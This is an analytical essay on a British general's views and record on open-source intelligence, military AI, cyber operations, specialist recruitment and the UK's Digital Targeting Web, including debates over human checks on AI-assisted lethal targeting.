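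Karalis (2022), in *Open-source intelligence in Ukraine*, warned that an enemy may target civilians who report troop positions, though she thought the practice made little difference in Ukraine, where Russian forces were already breaking the laws of war. Those laws protect civilians only while they take no direct part in the fighting, and reporting a target may count as taking part. Hockenhull mentioned ethical and moral challenges but did not explore them, saying that Ukrainians were committed to a war of national survival. His answer fits Ukraine better than a smaller war, in which a government might encourage civilians to take the same risks for less reason.

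Karalis also argued that open sources can be lost once people know who is using them, much as an intercepted telephone line can. This weakens the contrast between open and secret sources. Russian troops learned to blur identifying details in their footage and to switch off location services, and Google disabled live traffic data in Ukraine soon after the invasion to protect local people.

Hockenhull regarded the preference for secret material as a bias to overcome. Officials told Janjeva and colleagues that discussion in a crisis meeting shifts towards a secret report as soon as somebody presents one, although the "secret" stamp often reflects the sensitivity of the source rather than the value of the information. Security rules add to the problem because many analysts cannot browse the internet freely at their desks, which one academic compared to forecasting the weather with the best computer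 models but no window.

A more respectable case for putting secret sources first appears in *Open-Source Intelligence and the War in Ukraine* (TZ and Hayman, 2023), an Israeli response to the RUSI talk. Tamir Hayman is a former head of Israeli military intelligence. The paper agreed that ignoring open sources would now be irresponsible, but concluded that they could only be a "supplementary layer" to more accurate classified sources. Hockenhull wanted open sources to be the base and secret intelligence the supplement. The limit he himself placed on open sources suggests that neither order suits every question. They are a sensible starting point for locating an armoured division, but a poor one for judging a president's intentions. The routes he published in February 2022 came from secret intelligence, so his best-known success does not illustrate the change he was asking for.

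The law helps his case in one respect. Janjeva and colleagues note that investigators who can find something with a public search engine have a legal duty to prefer that to more intrusive covert methods. But thresholds differ between departments and internal policy adds restrictions, so officials may avoid material they could lawfully use. Privacy remains a concern even when each item is public, because software can combine thousands of harmless posts into a detailed record of one person's life.

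Hockenhull wanted officials to give more weight to the consequences of moving too slowly than to always complying with what he called "legislative policy". The evidence from Janjeva and colleagues supports him if he meant cautious internal rules that go beyond the law, but if he meant the law itself, no official could properly agree.

### AI and decisions that may kill

He was more cautious about AI and lethal force in an undated Forces News interview, *UK must 'exploit' AI opportunities whilst remaining morally sound*. The interview probably took place in about January 2024, because a companion interview about his career includes a Forces News photograph of him credited 25 January 2024.

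In the AI interview, he said the technology was helping analysts identify targets faster and more accurately, and was moving their work "up the value chain". He had used the same phrase a few months earlier at DSEI, where his keynote presented AI as a way to raise productivity (Hockenhull, 2023, *Gen Jim Hockenhull DSEI 2023 Keynote*). In intelligence, this means software does the first search through images and messages while analysts work out what the results mean. Ukraine was already working this way. A UK Parliament Defence Committee report describes Ukraine's use of AI to locate Russian forces from social media and other open-source data.

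He warned that opponents might use AI against British forces, and that British forces might use it without understanding it. Decisions in defence can lead to people's deaths, he said, so those who make them need to be sure they are acting accurately and properly, and must know how the AI is working and what it is doing. He did not say how much knowledge would be enough. Nobody can fully trace how a large neural network reaches a particular answer, but a commander can know how often a system has been wrong in tests, in what conditions it fails and which data it used. That weaker standard is achievable, but it depends on honest testing in conditions close to those of war.

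By contrast, his 2022 remarks treated delay as worse than incomplete compliance. The two positions are compatible if the rules vary with the stakes. An air strike would need stricter rules than a report about a convoy, because an analyst can correct a mistaken report the next morning but nobody can undo a strike. But Hockenhull also wanted data to move freely between organisations, so an image collected under relaxed rules for general awareness may later help to select a target. The stricter rules would have to apply at that point, with a record of where the image came from.

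Time pressure makes this harder. In his 2026 interview with The Record, Hockenhull asked whether he would take action that might kill someone based on another country's information, without further review. When a missile is on its way, there may be no time for a second check, and he thought Britain would have to accept such arrangements on a much larger scale. Assurance would then have to come from testing both the software and the ally's process beforehand.

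The public has few ways to judge whether the armed forces meet his standard. *Britain's military AI revolution* (Overton, 2026) criticises the secrecy of the British programme, its reliance on private contractors and its weak safeguards. *The United Kingdom's Military AI Ambitions Need Guardrails* (Cole and Wilkinson, 2026) also calls for firmer limits. Both articles appeared after Hockenhull retired and are aimed at government policy. He has made no known public statement about advanced AI escaping human control. His recorded concerns are about reliability, misuse by opponents and the ethics of using AI in war.

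### Career or office

Hockenhull's career probably explains these interests. He had worked on army surveillance from 2009 and on information integration from 2015. He was arguing for open sources in 2019, well before he led Strategic Command. In his speech that year, he called himself the first career intelligence officer to be chief, and said his organisation was becoming more professional and was "no longer a sport for gifted amateurs".

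His later posts are stronger evidence of where his view of open sources came from than his eight years with agents in Northern Ireland. That work could just as easily have made him a defender of secret sources. He may have learned from it how little a few good reports can show, as the jigsaw comparison suggests, but he has not publicly linked it to his view of open sources.

Generals with quite different careers were also asking for connected sensors and AI. General Sir Richard Barrons, an artillery officer, led Joint Forces Command, as Strategic Command was then called. Shephard Media's *UK Joint Force to transform ISR* quotes his complaint at a London conference: "What nobody is selling me is a connected system." He wanted surveillance that ran from space through aircraft and ships to the seabed. The report gives the date as 18 January but no year; it was probably 2016, because 18 January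 fell on a weekend in the two earlier years of his command.

General Sir Patrick Sanders, an infantry officer and Hockenhull's predecessor at Strategic Command, went further on AI. In May 2021 he promised to adopt it "at scale", according to The Stack, and argued that people could not defend against drone swarms or AI-enabled cyber attacks without machines. In *UK Strategic Commander DSEI 2021 Speech*, Sanders (2021) said advantage in battle would come from sensing, understanding and directing forces faster than the enemy. He also wanted software to exploit freely available information. Hockenhull spoke at the DSEI fair the same week.

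Others shared even Hockenhull's criticism of secrecy. Major General Tom Copinger-Symes, the command's director of military digitalisation, complained in Military Technology (2021) that "We obsess about intelligence data". According to Shephard Media's *Push for greater use of open source data, says senior British officer*, Lieutenant General Charlie Stickland, who ran overseas operations, saw substantial value in data that nobody had formally checked. Interest in AI has also continued since they left those posts. The *Chief of Defence Staff speech at London Tech Week* of June 2026 concentrated on two of its implications for defence: an advantage in decision-making, and a technical lead through research and development.

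Hockenhull's interest in AI and connected sensors can therefore be explained mostly by his post and the period. Any commander of the joint force would have had reason to want both, and DSEI is where senior officers tell industry what to build. His language also moved closer to Sanders's after he took over Strategic Command. The 2019 speech was mainly about understanding events, while in the 2023 speech he called for linking sensors in one domain with weapons in another and for making defence "more lethal".

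His career shows more clearly in how he treated evidence. Barrons and Sanders spoke mainly about gathering information and acting on it quickly. Hockenhull asked which kinds of source suited which kinds of question, and told an audience of open-source enthusiasts where their methods failed. In 2023 he called for evidence-based decisions in place of "decision-based evidence", meaning facts picked to justify a choice already made. In 2024 he added that secrecy was keeping cyber work out of commanders' plans, because specialists did the work in closed compartments and commanders could not be sure of having it when they needed it.

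## Leading Strategic Command: cyber, people and the Digital Targeting Web

Hockenhull regarded integration as his most important task at Strategic Command. He wanted the army, navy, air force and his own specialists to share data and plan together. His command could write the rules for connecting a ship's radar to an army headquarters, but the navy owned the ship and a private company might control its software. He therefore depended heavily on persuasion, and other people had to deliver much of what he announced.

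### Common standards and the resistance to them

In his September 2023 speech at DSEI, Hockenhull introduced the Integration Design Authority, a new team in Strategic Command. It would draw up a blueprint for the systems that all the services use, specify what information one system must be able to send another, and set the technical standards for sending it. These standards matter because a computer that combines reports from two radars may show one aircraft as two if the radars record positions in different formats or one clock runs a few seconds slow.

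He told the companies in the audience that vendor lock-in would undermine the effort. A customer is locked in when it is very expensive to change supplier or connect another firm's product, usually because the first firm controls the data format. He also complained about restrictive practices and suppliers who would not guarantee support during a conflict. His appeal at an arms fair was unlikely to change much, because a closed system can bring its maker decades of upgrade and repair work. The ministry has more influence when it writes contracts, because it can refuse to pay for equipment without open interfaces.

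The services can also have good reasons to resist. Each must be ready to fight with what it has, and a navy that waits for a joint standard may go without an upgrade it needs now. RUSI's *Making Sense of Britain's Digital Targeting Web* (2025), by Noah Sylvia and Laurence Thomson, warned that leaving each service to improve its own targeting systems was quick but could entrench separate approaches. Sylvia and Thomson also found that the ministry lacked a clear picture of its own computer systems. That would make any blueprint hard to apply.

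Since 2023 the ministry has worked on common standards and a reference architecture, the technical plan that suppliers build to. But in RUSI's *The UK's Digital Targeting Web*, published in November 2026, Sylvia was still urging the ministry to release them. Until it does, a company that wants to cooperate has to rely on contacts inside the ministry to learn what its product must connect to.

### Cyber as a continuous campaign

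In his February 2024 speech at RUSI, Hockenhull said cyber operators dealt with Britain's adversaries day and night, while much of the rest of defence was preparing for a conflict. Their networks served 230,000 users on half a million devices at 1,300 sites. Weapons, sensors and radios depend on software and radio signals, so he saw the cyber and electromagnetic domain as part of every other kind of operation.

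He nevertheless thought cyber attacks were rarely decisive on their own. He rejected the idea that they had hardly featured in Ukraine, citing a sustained Russian campaign in the three months before the invasion and the December 2023 attack on Kyivstar, a mobile phone network. But Ukraine had prepared, large companies had helped it, and the government kept working. He thought the Kyivstar attack was meant mainly to shock the public.

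Electronic warfare, which includes jamming radio and satellite navigation signals, worried him at least as much. Russia had roughly one major jamming system for every ten kilometres of front, and Hockenhull cited RUSI research suggesting that about 10,000 drones a month were failing in those conditions. Britain had largely moved away from this kind of warfare during twenty years in Iraq and Afghanistan.

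In 2026 he told The Record that cyber tools are also perishable. A stored missile changes little before it is fired, but a cyber tool usually depends on a flaw in a particular system. The system's owner can remove that flaw with a routine update, perhaps without knowing anyone was using it. He compared the tools to Lego bricks, which skilled people assemble for one target at one moment. Operators therefore have to keep finding new ways in. He doubted that a government that reorganises so often, with budgets lasting only four years, could sustain this work.

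Cyber capabilities are a poor deterrent because an opponent who sees what Britain can do will fix the flaw that made it possible. Hockenhull suggested that Britain could carry out an operation covertly and then privately tell the opponent it was responsible. This avoids a public confrontation, although the opponent can still look for the flaw. He also thought it too narrow to assume that a cyber attack needs a cyber response, since a government can also use diplomatic and other means.

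This view conflicts somewhat with his wish to give commanders firm assurance that cyber support would be available when they needed it. Less secrecy would let them plan for it earlier but would not stop an opponent from installing an update the night before an attack, so commanders would still need a second way to achieve the same result.

### The National Cyber Force and the attack figures

The government established the National Cyber Force, Britain's offensive cyber organisation, in 2020, when Hockenhull was Chief of Defence Intelligence. He calls himself one of its architects, but several organisations built the force, and it is unclear from that description which decisions were his. As head of Strategic Command, he oversaw the force jointly with the director of GCHQ.

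At the 2023 conference covered by The Record, he described how the force combines military planning, GCHQ's technical knowledge and MI6's experience of secret operations. It works against online child abuse, organised crime, terrorism and hostile states, and would attack military targets in a war. Other countries have separate military cyber commands. A single force makes better use of scarce specialists, but the police and the military may need the same people at the same time, and he expected its work with the police to grow. He has said the force is having a significant impact but gave no examples that outsiders could check, which is normal for covert work.

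In 2023 Hockenhull spoke of over 6 million attacks in a year on Britain's own military networks. In *General Sir Jim Hockenhull's DSEI 2025 Keynote Speech*, he reported over 90,000 attempts in two years by Russian-speaking actors to penetrate military systems (Hockenhull, 2025). The lower figure does not show that attacks fell, because the first covers every attacker and probably includes automated scanning, while the second covers only Russian-speaking actors' attempts to get in.

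The Ministry of Defence's *Defence Investment Plan*, published on 30 June 2026, gives a third version. It reports over 90,000 attacks a year and doesn't mention Russian speakers. Someone may have turned a two-year count for one group into an annual total for all groups.

### Recruiting specialists

Hockenhull had two recruitment ideas. The first, which has less evidence behind it, was a bursary for sixth-formers who would study science, technology or computing and then join the forces or the civil service. He announced it in 2023. The pilot offered 100 bursaries in Lancashire, near the National Cyber Force's planned new base at Samlesbury, and he hoped to expand to thousands. In his 2024 and 2025 speeches, he did not say how many students had taken up a bursary or gone on to serve.

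In 2024 he called the contest for digital talent the first battle of the next war and judged that Britain was losing it. He proposed training recruits in cyber before deciding which service they should join, and paying them for their skills instead of their rank. He expected most to leave by the age of 25, work in industry, serve as reservists and perhaps return later at a higher rank. He said someone who had run a business could hardly take over an armoured brigade but might well fill a senior cyber post.

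The direct-entry scheme put part of this into practice. Previously, an army recruit could spend four to seven years in training and first postings before reaching a cyber job. The first direct entrants did brief basic military training, then went straight to specialist instruction. They joined in August, probably in 2025, and graduated in November. Within months they were working in the National Cyber Force and defensive units. Hockenhull put the group at about 40 people, one of whom dropped out.

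He said this was far below normal losses in military training. That is encouraging, but one loss in a group of 40 is weak evidence, because it is statistically compatible with a true dropout rate anywhere from almost zero to about 13 per cent. These were also the first volunteers for a short, well-publicised course, so later groups may be less committed. The result does show that the forces can train some specialists in months, but it is too early to know how good they will be after two years in the job, or whether those who leave will come back as reservists.

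By June 2026 the ministry was recruiting a second group, of unstated size, according to its investment plan. The plan credits the government elected in 2024 with starting the scheme, but Hockenhull had publicly called for the main idea five months before the election. He still met resistance from people in the services he called traditionalists, who run large training systems and find it easier to treat all recruits alike. By 2026 he was more hopeful but described the effort as a work in progress.

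### The change to CSOC and its five tasks

In May 2025 the Ministry of Defence's *UK to deliver pioneering battlefield system and bolster cyber warfare capabilities* announced a new Cyber and Electromagnetic Command. In September Strategic Command became CSOC, a broader organisation than the one announced. CSOC was a military command alongside the three services and kept Strategic Command's special forces, medical staff and overseas headquarters. Within it, a new Defence Cyber and Electromagnetic Force would protect military networks and coordinate work on the radio spectrum. The National Cyber Force stayed separate and kept responsibility for offensive cyber operations.

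Hockenhull gave CSOC five priority tasks that month, some with deadlines. The first included the Digital Warfighting Group, which would send digital specialists on operations alongside conventional troops. The table compares the five tasks with the position in the investment plan at the end of June 2026, three months after he left.

| Task | His deadline | Position in the plan |
|---|---|---|
| Defence Cyber and Electromagnetic Force | November 2025 | Established that month; over 500 people by June 2026 |
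| Digital Warfighting Group | July 2026 | Work under way |
| Digital Targeting Web | Transform fighting power by 2030 | In development |
| Military Intelligence Services | None given | Established in December 2025 |
| Defence Counter-Intelligence Unit | November 2025 | Mentioned, with no founding date |
| Better military medical services | None given | New spending, with no overall measure of success |

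The cyber force met its deadline. Bringing scattered teams under one commander in a few months is a real achievement, but setting up an organisation is usually quicker than improving its work. A fair test would be whether the force finds intruders sooner and repairs damage faster than the separate teams did, but the ministry has published no figures for either.

### How the Digital Targeting Web would work

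The Digital Targeting Web is the largest of the five tasks. The government announced it in May 2025 and promised more than £1 billion for it. Parliament's science office, POST, describes it as a set of connected systems made up of sensors that detect a threat, people and software that decide what to do, and "effectors" that act, such as missiles or electronic jammers.

In one of POST's hypothetical examples, a Royal Navy ship detects enemy drones flying towards a British base on an island. The ship shoots down some, but others get past. Its systems automatically send the drones' position and preliminary identification to a headquarters, where software can compare the ship's report with data from other sensors, remove duplicates and suggest which weapon could reach the drones in time. People at the headquarters confirm the threat and order a nearby RAF jet to attack, while troops at the base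 receive the same information and prepare their defences.

Hockenhull wanted the system to work across national borders too. In his example, a Royal Navy system detects the threat and a Dutch air force aircraft strikes it. For that to work, the Dutch network must also accept British data at the right level of secrecy, the two countries must mean the same thing by "hostile", and Dutch rules must allow the pilot to fire. He said the most important technical change was to protect each piece of data wherever it travels, since guarding the edge of a single network does little to protect information that leaves it.

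He conceded that the logic was old. Britain has pursued connected forces for more than twenty years under the name Network Enabled Capability. He thought the difference now was the number of missiles and drones and how quickly forces must respond to them. Ukraine has shown that such a system can work at scale. Its government says its digital combat system, DELTA, supported up to 2,000 successful strikes a day in 2025.

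### Programmes, money and dates

The Digital Targeting Web joins programmes that the services already run, and Hockenhull told companies in 2025 not to expect a single contract for it. The army has ASGARD, which links sensors, AI and long-range weapons, and RAPSTONE, which is meant to quickly make its forces more lethal. The navy has StrikeNet, and the RAF has NEXUS, which passes information between aircraft and ground units. All of them will depend on the Digital Backbone, the ministry's programme for shared networks, cloud storage and data services. POST reports that the backbone is behind schedule.

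The 2026 investment plan allocates £1.8 billion to the web and £5.5 billion to the backbone over the four years to 2030. ASGARD receives a further £370 million over four years, after £100 million in the previous two years and £70 million in the current one. The ministry intends to spend at least £17 billion on the web and backbone together from 2030 to 2035. Janes (2026) called the £1.8 billion "additional", but the plan lists it only as a four-year total, so it may include the £1 billion promised in 2025.

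The web's target dates have become harder to follow. In its 2025 Strategic Defence Review, the government accepted a recommendation to deliver the web in 2027, with a basic working version in 2026. A minister repeated the 2026 date in February 2026, according to UK Defence Journal's *UK Digital Targeting Web minimum product due this year* (2026). Sylvia and Thomson understood that full operational capability would follow by the end of 2027, but the investment plan lists full operating capability as a goal for 2030 to 2035. Unless officials are using the term in two senses, the complete system has slipped by more than two years.

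Hockenhull left before the first version of the Digital Targeting Web was due, so his record in the post is mostly plans, early trials and the organisation he set up. The clearest practical result is the army's use of an ASGARD prototype on a NATO exercise in Estonia in 2025, although the army led that programme. In March 2026 the ministry published *The Digital Targeting Web Challenge Book 2026*, which listed six problems it wanted industry to help solve, including sharing data between isolated locations, getting systems to work together and finding people with the right skills. Hockenhull had raised much the same problems in 2023.

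Military AI, on which the web depends, was also at an early stage. In the *Chief of Defence Staff speech at London Tech Week*, Air Chief Marshal Sir Richard Knighton said CSOC's analysts were using AI to cut some identification and response times from weeks to hours. But he called the armed forces' uses of AI "small scale and to some extent experimental". He had set up a separate taskforce, reporting directly to him, to get around the usual bureaucracy.

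### Authority and measurement

Hockenhull said in 2025 that CSOC's new responsibility for targeting gave it the authority to design a coherent system. Sylvia and Thomson doubted this, writing that CSOC coordinated the work but had little power to compel the services, and that a separate procurement organisation, the National Armaments Director Group, was responsible for technical delivery. If the two organisations disagree, a service can continue with its own plans until they resolve the dispute.

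They also objected that the web had no defined end state. Officials spoke of increasing the "scale, pace and precision" of targeting by 2030, and Hockenhull of a tenfold increase in lethality, but neither gave a baseline. A flexible programme can still have measurable aims. The ministry could record the time from detection to decision, the share of navy detections that an army weapon can use, and how often the software mistakes one object for another. RUSI has suggested NATO's large STEADFAST DEFENDER exercise in 2027 as the first serious test.

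Money was a problem for smaller firms. In 2025 the web's managers expected no dedicated funds until 2027, so companies had to invest their own time or work through existing contracts, which is easier for large contractors. The investment plan also arrived late, and witnesses told the Defence Committee in March 2026 how the delay was affecting industry.

Sylvia's 2026 assessment was more favourable. He judged that the web had strong foundations and had made significant progress, including on technical integration, but found gaps in putting it into practice. His first recommendation was to give its leaders more authority and resources, and he also called for clearer funding, more digital skills and tests at realistic scale. RUSI's work on the subject has industry sponsors, including Thales and Leonardo, though RUSI says it remains independent. Sylvia's criticisms are still credible because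 they match the ministry's own list of unsolved problems.

### Acting on an ally's data

In 2026 Hockenhull raised the most difficult case for the Digital Targeting Web, in which an ally's warning of an incoming missile leaves no time for a second check. He said Britain already accepts this risk with some close partners. But the Dutch pilot in his example could not inspect British software in the few seconds available, and so could not meet Hockenhull's condition that people making lethal decisions understand their AI.

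British and Dutch engineers would have to understand the system on the pilot's behalf. They would test it together, report its error rates to both air forces, and agree how certain an identification must be before a pilot may act on it. Hockenhull did not distinguish between shooting down an incoming missile, which has nobody on board, and bombing a launcher beside a block of flats, where a mistake kills people and there may be several minutes to check. Trusting a tested procedure is reasonable in the first case but much less so in the second.

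A lack of time is sometimes a lack of staff. RUSI's *Modern Targeting in European Militaries* (2026) quotes a European general who wants to identify 3,000 targets a day. If software got 1% of them wrong, an invented but fairly generous rate, it would produce 30 false targets a day. Giving all 3,000 a two-minute human check would take 100 hours, or about 13 people working eight-hour shifts. Two minutes is not long, but an army that can afford the missiles can also afford to employ these people. Commanders could then reserve the exemption for attacks already on their way.

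The web's own team takes a different view. Its principle, quoted by UK Defence Journal, is that legal, ethical and security checks "must accelerate tempo, not constrain it". The RUSI researchers replied that safeguards inherently slow things down because they are extra steps. The principle makes some sense if it means doing checks in advance, for example by agreeing a list of hospitals and schools that nobody may attack. But such a list goes out of date, and someone still needs time to notice that a building's use has changed.

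The researchers also warned that one country's system may mark a site as off limits because a strike would put civilians at too much risk, while an ally's unconnected system marks it as a legitimate target. Shared data would therefore have to carry each country's restrictions with the coordinates. British policy requires a human to be accountable for any use of lethal force. If British software misidentifies a target and a Dutch pilot destroys it, each government could reasonably blame the other, so they would need to agree who is responsible before connecting their systems.
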